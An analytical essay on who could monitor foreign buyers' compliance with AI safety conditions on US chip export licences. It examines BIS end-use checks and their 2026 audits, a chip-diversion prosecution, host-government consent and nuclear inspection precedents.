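# Who would monitor recipients' compliance with AI safety conditions on chip exports

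## Chip export conditions and the four possible monitors

AI chips are processors designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has tightly restricted sales of the most powerful ones abroad, especially to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues licences and investigates violations.

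So far, the US government has mostly made chip exports conditional on buyers keeping the chips where they are and away from certain customers. Some researchers and a few members of Congress want access to depend on AI safety as well, such as whether a buyer tests a model before releasing it. The plausible monitors are the exporting government's agencies, private auditors, the cloud companies that run data centres, and the AI safety institute of the buyer's country. Almost nobody has yet monitored an AI safety commitment attached to exported chips, so most of the evidence for or against each candidate has to come from related fields.

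### How a licence follows a chip abroad

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's technical classification, the destination country, who will use it and for what, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to set conditions, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

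Under an ordinary sales contract, the seller's only remedy against a buyer who broke a promise would be to sue. Export law reaches further because the chip stays under American jurisdiction after it is sold. Sending it on to a third country is a "reexport", and handing it to another company in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require new permission from BIS, whoever does it. In January 2026 a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its subsidiary in China had made an in-country transfer of chipmaking equipment to a factory on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations.

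The remote-access rule of November 2026 extends the principle, because a foreign data centre can now need a licence just to change which customers its chips serve. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Individuals who break the rules face prison, fines and the loss of export licences. Companies face fines, probation and compulsory audits. A foreign firm with no staff or assets in the United States may not worry much about an American fine, but it will probably worry about losing next year's chips, which BIS can block.

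Export law is hard to use for AI safety because it mostly tracks where an object goes and who holds it. A company that trains a dangerous model on chips it lawfully holds has not reexported or transferred anything. BIS would have to make careful conduct a condition of the licence, or define careless training as a forbidden use, and it isn't clear how far its authority to do so extends. Lawyers have already raised a similar doubt about the November rule. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, and it had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and BIS issued its rule while the bill was still a proposal.

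### What American rules ask of buyers

A diversion condition is an export term covering where chips are and who may use them, while a safety condition covers how the recipient develops, tests or deploys AI. "Recipient" here means the foreign company or state body that receives the chips or runs the data centre that holds them.

As of December 2026, US export rules include conditions against diversion and security requirements that serve the same purpose, but no general duty to develop AI safely. The terms of individual licences are mostly confidential, so a company's licence could include a one-off promise about model testing without outsiders knowing, though none is publicly known.

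The fullest recent list of conditions comes from the January 2026 policy under which BIS will consider sales of certain older AI chips to China. Sellers and buyers must screen customers, maintain security and know-your-customer (KYC) checks (checks of a customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose), certify that the sales will not leave American buyers short of chips, and submit to independent testing. The tests take place in the United States and cover the hardware, and nobody tests the models that the Chinese buyer later trains.

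The November rule also concerns location and customers, since BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule abolished two older schemes. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had never enforced. The other was the data-centre version of the "validated end user" scheme, which let foreign companies approved in advance by BIS receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

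The validated-end-user scheme came closest to judging how a recipient behaves. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centres that October. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants had to show good physical, cyber and personnel security, no ties to foreign military or intelligence users, and a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. The human-rights test, which is no longer in force, concerned conduct, but it covered only the company's general character at the time of application and set no terms for training or releasing a model.

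### Proposals to ask for more

The idea of trading chips for responsible behaviour is a few years old. In July 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) that the United States and its democratic allies could use their lead in AI to promote its peaceful uses while trying to contain its dangers. His model was Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and the way the United States had then used its lead in nuclear technology. A few weeks later, in the podcast *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) presented the plan as a way to regulate AI supply chains to promote safe development.

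Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the United Arab Emirates in late 2024. Their paper, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, says that conditions on export licences could secure commitments to develop and deploy AI responsibly, as well as to improve cybersecurity. It cites the Emirati company G42 as evidence that such leverage works. Under American pressure, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and removed Chinese equipment, which one of its representatives valued at $1.7–2 billion. Washington then reportedly approved Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the country.

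That large concession suggests that a buyer will give up a lot for chips. It is weaker evidence about safety conditions, because everything G42 gave up concerned China and security. Even these promises were hard to verify. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese holdings had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle overseen, like G42, by the UAE's national security adviser.

The United States can also demand only so many promises in exchange for chips. CSIS thought the American position was strong because China could not match the whole package of chips, models and cloud services at scale, but that could change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured using chips as leverage in deals with geopolitical "swing states", but warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets. Safety conditions also have to compete for bargaining power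 with conditions against diversion to China, which is Washington's main concern.

Only one set of bills found so far would make AI safeguards in the recipient country a legal condition of export. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes protective laws. Section 4 would forbid exporting chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones the bill demands at home. Those laws would include federal review and approval of AI products before release. They would also cover electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies, union jobs and the sharing of AI's profits with workers, so a country with strict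 AI testing but weak unions might not qualify.

The export ban would start on the day of enactment, so other countries would need to have such laws in force before the United States passed its own.

As a safety condition the clause is blunt. It judges the country's statute book and takes no notice of what the recipient does. A reckless company in a country with good laws could buy chips, and a careful one across the border could not. Nor does the clause give anybody the job of checking that a foreign government applies its laws. The contrast with the domestic half of the bill is striking: there the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and hold up future permits. (Approving a whole country's system in place of individual companies has a long history in medicines and aviation, and it can work, but those schemes have assessors.)

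The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), which noted that most lawmakers of both parties reject a moratorium. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version, introduced on 24 June, as still in committee. Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

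### An invented data centre

Since no real licence contains the conditions at issue, it helps to have an imaginary one. Suppose that a foreign data centre holds 50,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing. **This example is invented**, and so are its terms. Burga's figures put a chip of this kind at about $25,000, which makes the whole consignment worth roughly $1.25 billion. The export licence sets three conditions:

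- (a) No chip leaves the site.
- (b) The recipient tests any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing went into training a model.)
- (c) The recipient reports serious incidents within 15 days.

Condition (a) is a diversion condition, and (b) and (c) are safety conditions. Condition (b) requires a test but doesn't restrict the result, so a recipient could find that its model helps people make weapons, release it the next day, and still comply. A government could write a stricter term, but then the monitor would have to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

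### The four tasks of a monitor

The monitor gathers evidence about compliance, verifies that it is genuine, judges whether it shows a breach, and reports to someone who can act. Punishing a breach is a separate role.

The CSIS visit to the Emirates shows how far apart these can be. The researchers toured a G42 data centre and interviewed people from G42 and Microsoft, who told them that security there matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers said they had found nothing to dispute this, but they did not confirm it. They also left open whether commercial-grade security would be enough against spies working for a state. They published their report, but they had no power to stop a shipment, and nobody had asked them to recommend for or against one.

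Verification matters most where the recipient, or someone earlier in the supply chain, is lying. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster, workers in American warehouses put a fictitious brand on the chips and described them in the paperwork as "adapters". The documents allegedly named customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. A monitor who carefully read all those documents would have learned nothing useful.

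Reporting depends on who the monitor works for. If an auditor finds that the recipient in the invented example released a model without testing it, but the auditor's contract allows it to tell only the recipient, BIS won't learn of the violation and can't enforce the licence. Different bodies can share the four tasks. A cloud company could supply usage logs for a government laboratory to judge, though each handover gives someone another chance to leave something out.

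### Counting chips and judging conduct

To monitor condition (a), an inspector can pick serial numbers at random from the exporter's list of the 50,000 chips it shipped and ask to see those chips. If the recipient has secretly sold 500 chips, or 1% of the total, and the inspector checks 300, the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 5%. The inspection therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. It would almost certainly fail to detect the theft of a single chip, which is also a breach, but a government worried about foreign supercomputers can tolerate that.

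Some of this work can be done without a visit. A trusted server can send a signal to a chip and time the reply, and since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is not far away. Burga proposes this method and says newer chips can already support it. It locates a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles, so it could show that a chip had not gone to China but not that it was still in the building. A recipient could hide chips' locations by taking them offline, but that would give BIS a reason to inspect. Burga is arguing for the technique, and his claim that faking the replies at scale would be very difficult still needs testing against a determined government. Even so, the task is well defined, because the number of chips is known and each is either there or not.

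No such list exists for condition (b). The monitor doesn't know in advance how many models the recipient has trained, so it has nothing to draw a sample from. As a rough estimate, the site could complete at most about six training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, all 50,000 chips together would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach 10^26 in 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

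A monitor watching the electricity meter would see a busy data centre for those 58 days, but it would see much the same if the recipient were training twenty smaller models or answering questions from millions of users. The recipient could also do half the training at another site, and neither site would appear to have passed the threshold. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs internal records of what the chips were doing and a way to know the records are complete. Burga mentions chips that meter their own use as one future answer, but warns that some such mechanisms may take years of research.

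An auditor with no knowledge of AI could check that a test report exists and is dated before the model's release. Judging whether the test was any good is much harder, because a developer can ask a model a few lazy questions about weapons, get useless answers and record that the model is harmless. A competent monitor would want the full test results and access to the model, so that it could repeat some of the tests and make sure that the version tested was the version released. It would also want to talk to the staff who ran the tests, because they know what they left out.

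Condition (c) depends even more on people. An outsider couldn't tell whether a year without incident reports was a safe year or a year of cover-ups. To enforce the 15-day limit, a monitor would also have to establish what the recipient knew and when. If an engineer notices on 1 March that a model has been breaking into other companies' computers, and a manager accepts on 20 March that this was "serious", it is unclear which date starts the 15 days. Counting chips won't settle that, but internal messages or an employee willing to talk might.

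### Four candidates and three criteria

The exporting government's agencies are the obvious candidates, since they already issue the licences. BIS carries out end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer before or after shipment to confirm who uses an item and how. The second candidate is an accredited auditor, a private firm that a public authority approves to check compliance and report back to it, much as accountants audit companies under public supervision. The third is a cloud provider, which rents out computing power from data centres it owns or operates. Unlike the others, it already has access to the data centres, and it is sometimes the recipient itself. The fourth is the recipient country's AI safety institute, a government body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The exporting government would rely on the institute's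 findings under mutual recognition, an agreement by which one authority accepts another's inspections or tests in place of its own.

Capacity means the staff, skill, legal access and technical means that a monitor has to detect a breach, and it varies with the condition. For example, an export officer who can find a missing server may not know how to test a model for biological weapons knowledge. A laboratory with the staff to run that test may have no right to enter the data centre.

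A monitor is independent if it is free from the influence of anyone who would gain from an unreported breach or a false allegation. A recipient's own government might have reason to ignore a breach. G42's chairman, for example, is the UAE's national security adviser, so an Emirati institute that reported G42 to Washington would be accusing one of the most powerful people in its own state. The exporting government also has interests that could bias it. The United States now imposes a 25% tariff on some chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers, so the Treasury earns money from sales that a strict inspector might stop. In a trade dispute, the government might instead be tempted to allege a breach that didn't happen.

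Sovereignty cost is the control that a recipient country gives up over its territory, firms and data in order to be monitored. The country gives up very little if a signal locates a chip to within a hundred miles. It would give up a great deal by letting foreign officials question engineers at a national champion about an unreleased model, which is the kind of access most needed to monitor conditions (b) and (c).

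## The official record of export inspections by the US government

Of the four candidates, only BIS already sends people abroad to check what happened to American exports. In 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, published two reports on how well BIS does this. Both concern diversion, but BIS would probably use many of the same people and systems to enforce a safety condition.

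### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, divides an end-use check into five steps:

1. Targeting: specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, and propose which ones to check.
2. Scheduling: a specialist tells the foreign government or the company, or both, that a check is coming, and BIS arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.
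3. Inspection: an export control officer (a BIS official posted abroad) or an agent sent from the United States visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. Documentation: the specialist has five days to record the result in BIS's case database and recommend a rating, which a supervisor must approve.
5. Reporting: if the result is bad, the specialist adds the companies to an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to their future licence applications.

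Each check can receive one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the buyer is following the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that went to somebody else, and the specialist must then open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. BIS can put such a company on its public Unverified List, which restricts the company's trade.

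The unverified rating would be useful for enforcing safety conditions, because a buyer that refuses an inspection can lose easy access to later shipments without BIS having to prove that it cheated. In the invented example, a recipient that refused to hand over its test results under condition (b) could have trouble getting next year's chips, even if nobody could show that it had skipped the test.

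The scheduling step is less promising, since it gives a dishonest recipient time to prepare.

### What the auditors found

The May audit began with the 2,988 end-use checks in BIS's database for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023). Of these, 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk exports to those two countries, so its specialists concentrated on goods that might reach them through other countries. Officers' visits for the 676 checks led to 544 favourable ratings, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

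The auditors closely read 157 of the 676 files: all 132 with bad ratings and 25 with favourable ones. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the targets, and their supervisors.

BIS has a written guide to choosing targets, but most of the specialists either didn't know about it or didn't use it. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. They worked through millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets, a job that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". None of them had made a risk assessment.

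The paperwork was also poor. In 111 of the 157 cases, or 71%, specialists had not put the supporting records into the database. They produced more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked, but for seven checks they could find no records, not even the officer's report of the visit. Specialists sometimes sent cases for approval without photographs, emails or shipping documents, so supervisors approved ratings without seeing the evidence for them.

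BIS then failed to follow up some of the bad results. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, specialists added 26 to the watch list on time and 53 late, one of them by nearly two years. They never added the other 15. An officer who tried to inspect a company in Hong Kong got no response and found that it had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

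An earlier audit in 2020 had found several of the same faults, and BIS agreed then to write proper procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data but gave little help in deciding which shipments to inspect.

The second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), came out in June and is more relevant to AI chips because it covers China and Hong Kong. It looks at all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved there between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The auditors found 99 still open in the database, including 23 that had never taken place. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. The database can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open the records one by one to find overdue checks.

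The 23 missed checks covered goods worth about $1.75 million, enough to buy only about 70 AI chips at Burga's price of $25,000 each. (The public version of the report conceals what the goods were.) But half of the 76 other open cases had been waiting more than a year to be closed. Condition (c) gives a recipient 15 days to report a serious incident, but a monitor with this record might take much longer than that to read the recipient's report.

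According to both audits, BIS checks less than 1% of exports. In China and Hong Kong the share was far below 1%, with 642 checks on 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600.

### BIS's reply

In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to that comparison, with some reason. It pointed out that other agencies regulate many exports and that farm goods don't need national security inspections. Neither audit gives the share of exported AI chips that anyone has inspected, which would be the most relevant figure here.

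It also said that during the audit period it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States to cover the gaps.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May report. It called a proposed study of the cost of automation redundant because it was already working on automated tools. It also refused to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets targets for the number of checks in its annual performance plan. BIS accepted both recommendations in the June report but disputed the wording of the main finding and blamed the previous administration for weaknesses in enforcement.

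BIS defended its inspections mainly by saying that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks had come out badly, which it took as evidence that the inspections work. That figure combines 38 unfavourable checks with 94 unverified ones, which together make up 19.5% of the 676 checks. BIS's letter was open about this, but the auditors' summary of the letter described the whole 20% as "unfavorable outcomes". A reader of the summary could easily think that officers had found signs of a violation in one visit out of five, when they had found them in about one out of 18 (5.6%).

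Even 5.6% suggests that officers were visiting some of the right places. But specialists had picked these buyers as suspicious, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many buyers cheat in general. It also doesn't measure how many cheats BIS never visited or how many of the 544 favourable ratings were wrong.

### From Russian sanctions to AI chips

The targeting problems probably matter less for large AI data centres. Russia can obtain ordinary electronics through many small purchases, and a specialist has to guess which are suspicious. A site with 50,000 advanced chips is hard to overlook, and BIS would know about it from the licence application. A smuggler who buys chips in small lots through shell companies would be harder to spot, as in the Russian case.

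The problems with records and follow-up are probably much more relevant to monitoring AI safety conditions. Even a perfect inspection of a data centre is little use if the officer's report disappears, or if the recipient's name takes two years to reach the watch list. The audits describe BIS as it was some years ago, and it has since promised changes, so some of their findings may already be out of date.

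Enforcement is also slow. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened during the audit period about exports to Russia or Belarus. According to the auditors, a case generally takes four or five years. The prospect of a fine in five years may still deter a smuggler, but if a recipient releases a dangerous model without testing it, the model could be obsolete before BIS reaches a decision. Enforcing a safety condition would require a quicker response, such as pausing new shipments while BIS investigates.

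Neither audit can show whether the inspections were effective, because the auditors read files and interviewed staff. If an officer had looked at a warehouse full of convincing fakes and written "favourable", the file would have looked fine.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert its products to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

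The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

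Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummies", or nonworking physical replicas, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

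*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes the inspection as a post-shipment check in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly been diverted. It adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor during the company's own checks, and that the conspirators produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its purchases. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

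Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reported that his trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Everything above remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

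It isn't clear whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. The Justice Department describes them only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection. BIS and the FBI helped investigate the case, so the government did eventually find out.

Still, the case exposes a weakness in the sampling method for condition (a), which works only if the serial numbers are on real chips. If the recipient has replaced every missing chip with a good replica, an inspector who reads only labels could check all 50,000 and find nothing wrong. It would be better to pick servers at random, switch them on and run a short calculation, which a dummy couldn't do. The officer would need some technical training, and the servers would need power, which a warehouse may not have. But finding the servers boxed in a warehouse while the data centre is empty would itself be a reason to ask questions.

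Unannounced visits would also help, since relabeling thousands of servers takes time, but whether BIS can make them depends partly on the host government.

### Officers and money

If the 11 officers had made all 2,988 checks in 2022 and 2023 themselves, each would have made about 136 a year, or two to three a week. They had some help, so the actual number was lower. At close to that pace, an officer can visit a warehouse and write a report, but can't spend two weeks reviewing an AI model's test results.

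BIS has grown since then. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). The head of the agency, Kessler (2026), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and wanted 65. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked to more than double the whole enforcement unit, from 299 positions to 669, though he thought it should be "orders of magnitude larger".

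BIS requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with the $235 million Congress gave it for 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). Congress had not yet settled the 2027 amount when Kessler testified, and the previous year gives some reason to doubt that BIS would get all it requested. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2026 had offered $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), $68 million more than BIS received. BIS can also lose money that Congress has already approved. In March 2025 the White House budget office announced that it would block about $20 million of BIS's funds, more than a tenth of its budget (Axios, 2025).

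Such swings make it hard to build up a corps of inspectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. Much of the new money in 2022 and 2023 went to the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to a new office for the security of technology supply chains. A future emergency could likewise draw inspectors away from checking AI safety conditions.

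### Approving a company instead of a shipment

An end-use check starts from a particular export. That suits condition (a), but conditions (b) and (c) concern what a company does for years after the last chips arrive. A recipient might train its first large model long after BIS has finished checking the chips.

The validated-end-user scheme was a better fit in this respect, because BIS approved the company itself, which agreed in return to keep records and let US officials review its sites. BIS could have added a duty to test models and threatened to withdraw the approval if the company broke it. The company would then have risked losing its approval for as long as it held it, and BIS would have had the right to visit its sites again.

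This is mostly a point about legal design, since neither 2026 audit covers the scheme and there is little evidence of how well its reviews worked. A government that wanted to use this approach for AI safety would have to revive the data-centre version, which BIS has abolished, or write similar terms into ordinary licences.

### Whether BIS could judge a model test

BIS could do the clerical part of condition (b) now, but it doesn't appear to be hiring people who could judge the quality of a test. Kessler asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions to add engineers and technical experts who would help with licensing decisions and enforcement cases. They might determine, for example, whether a chip is powerful enough to need a licence. Kessler didn't mention testing models in his testimony, although its title included "the AI Arms Race".

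The obvious partner for BIS is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and is also part of the Commerce Department. BIS could make access to the recipient's model a condition of the licence, and CAISI could repeat some of the recipient's safety tests and tell BIS whether they were rigorous. If the recipient refused access, BIS could treat the safety condition as unverified.

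This division of labour seems sensible, but it adds another handover to a process where handovers already go badly. The specialists and officers in the May audit worked for the same agency, yet their evidence often did not reach the supervisor who approved the rating. If CAISI reported that a test was worthless, someone at BIS would have to understand why, decide whether it was a breach, and act before the model spread.

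Condition (c) may suit BIS better because criminal investigators routinely establish who knew what and when, and BIS has its own federal agents with full law enforcement powers. In the Super Micro case, the government's evidence includes the defendants' encrypted messages about how many servers to order and how to hide the scheme. Similar messages could show that a manager knew about a dangerous incident three weeks before reporting it. An investigator would still need an AI expert to explain whether the incident was serious.

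Two of the three defendants in the Super Micro case were in California, where agents could arrest them. A safety monitor might not have that advantage. If all the engineers and messages are in the recipient's country, BIS would need that country's help or the recipient's consent to investigate.

### Selling chips and policing them

BIS has punished large companies, which suggests that it does not simply protect exporters. Kessler listed a $252 million settlement with the American firm Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty for Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, and $36 million in penalties in a case involving the German company Bosch. BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

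But all three cases involved goods or software going where they shouldn't, which the US government regards as a threat to national security. An untested model in a friendly country is a different kind of problem. If BIS reported it, the government might have to stop a billion-dollar chip sale and annoy an ally to enforce a safety rule that it doesn't impose on companies at home. Officials would have many reasons to accept the recipient's explanation, including the potential loss of revenue where the Treasury earns money from the sales.

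The government's role in promoting sales can complicate prosecutions too. In a chip-smuggling case in Houston, a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to produce internal White House material on the president's dealmaking that had allowed advanced Nvidia chips to go to vetted customers in China. The judge withdrew the demand in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). A recipient accused of breaking a safety condition might well ask for similar records to argue that the government had enforced the condition only when doing so suited its trade policy.

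Foreign recipients also have reason to worry about false or exaggerated allegations. BIS carries out the investigations that lead to some American tariffs, and Kessler requested another $20 million for this work, which he praised for rebuilding domestic industry. An agency that helps American manufacturers compete with foreign ones would therefore be gathering evidence against foreign companies. Roll Call (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told Congress that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines. He presumably meant to reassure people worried about the budget, but a company facing an inspection might conclude that BIS has a financial reason to find violations.

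The existence of the two audits counts in BIS's favour. The inspector general could read its files, question its staff and publish embarrassing findings, though BIS had some details removed from the June report. But the inspector general protects American taxpayers and works for the same department as BIS. A recipient that thought BIS had accused it unfairly would probably want to appeal to someone outside the US government, and the end-use check process doesn't provide for that.

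## When host governments admit foreign inspectors

BIS can make a company in Malaysia keep records about its American chips, but it can't send an officer into the building unless Malaysia agrees. International law lets a state claim authority over some conduct abroad, as the United States does with reexports, but doesn't let its officials act on foreign soil without consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

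The company's permission may not be enough. Switzerland punishes anyone who performs official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorisation. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese recipient might therefore break Chinese law if it sent BIS its test results, as condition (b) of the invented licence requires.

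### Consent as the price of supply

A supplier can respond by refusing to sell to countries whose governments keep inspectors out. It can ask for inspection rights in a treaty before anything ships, or write them into a licence, and it can stop later shipments if the host blocks a visit.

A supplier's leverage to keep inspectors in place depends on what the buyer still needs. A nuclear power station needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its supplier can apply pressure for as long as the plant runs. But chips keep working for years after delivery, so a host content with the ones it had could shut the inspectors out and go on using them, although most buyers will want the next generation.

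### American visits in China

The United States and China agreed on end-use visits in an exchange of letters in April 2004. China's Ministry of Commerce arranged the visits and its officials went along, so the Chinese government could influence when inspectors came and knew what they had seen.

In 2007 BIS opened the validated-end-user scheme to Chinese companies, which had to accept reviews of their sites. The GAO warned the next year that the Chinese government hadn't agreed to these reviews and that the 2004 understanding did not cover them. Even though the companies had consented, BIS needed a further agreement with Beijing, which it reached in early 2009.

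By 2022 the ordinary visits had run into long delays. BIS could punish a company that hid from its inspectors, but it had no settled response when a ministry didn't answer. On 7 October 2022, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for putting a company on the Entity List. A memo from Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, set the deadlines. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS generally begins to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it moves the company to the Entity List, as *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* explains. A company whose government ignored a request made on 1 March could be moved to the Entity List from 29 June.

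The company faces restrictions even if it would have welcomed the inspectors. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is to blame, and BIS accepts in its rule that the cause may be outside the company's control. This is harsh on the company, but it gives the ministry a reason to reply to inspection requests.

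BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker YMTC and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and removed nine others that it had verified. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60-day period began immediately for everyone already listed. In December BIS removed another 27 organisations after verifying them, which suggests that the threat helped inspectors gain some access. The threat worked less well on Russia, which was still blocking checks, so BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List that same month. Russia had already lost most of its access to American technology, so it had little left to protect by cooperating.

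Sixty days is also long enough for a recipient to train a model and release it untested before the first deadline. The 50,000 chips in the hypothetical data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, and the recipient could also label dummy servers in less time than that.

### Nuclear inspections under Atoms for Peace

Nuclear suppliers have bargained over inspections for much longer. In 1955 the United States began signing agreements to supply friendly countries with research reactors and enriched uranium. Its later agreements on power reactors gave it the right to review a reactor's design, demand operating records, and send inspectors wherever they needed to go to account for the material. If the recipient broke its promises, the United States could stop supplying it and ask for the material back.

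Recipients objected most to the unequal burden of inspections. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, argued at the 1956 conference on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that inspections would fall on countries that needed help but not on those able to build weapons on their own. Recipients with their own nuclear industries could also reasonably worry about what American inspectors learned, because the inspectors worked for a government that was promoting American reactors.

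The IAEA's statute let it take over the inspections in a bilateral deal if both sides asked. Japan was the first to switch, in a September 1963 agreement with the United States and the agency. By then the United States had let the agency inspect four small American reactors, and in 1964 it added Yankee Rowe, a commercial power station in Massachusetts. This partly answered Bhabha, although American weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. Recipients also had more control than before, because they were members of the body that employed the inspectors and could reject individual ones.

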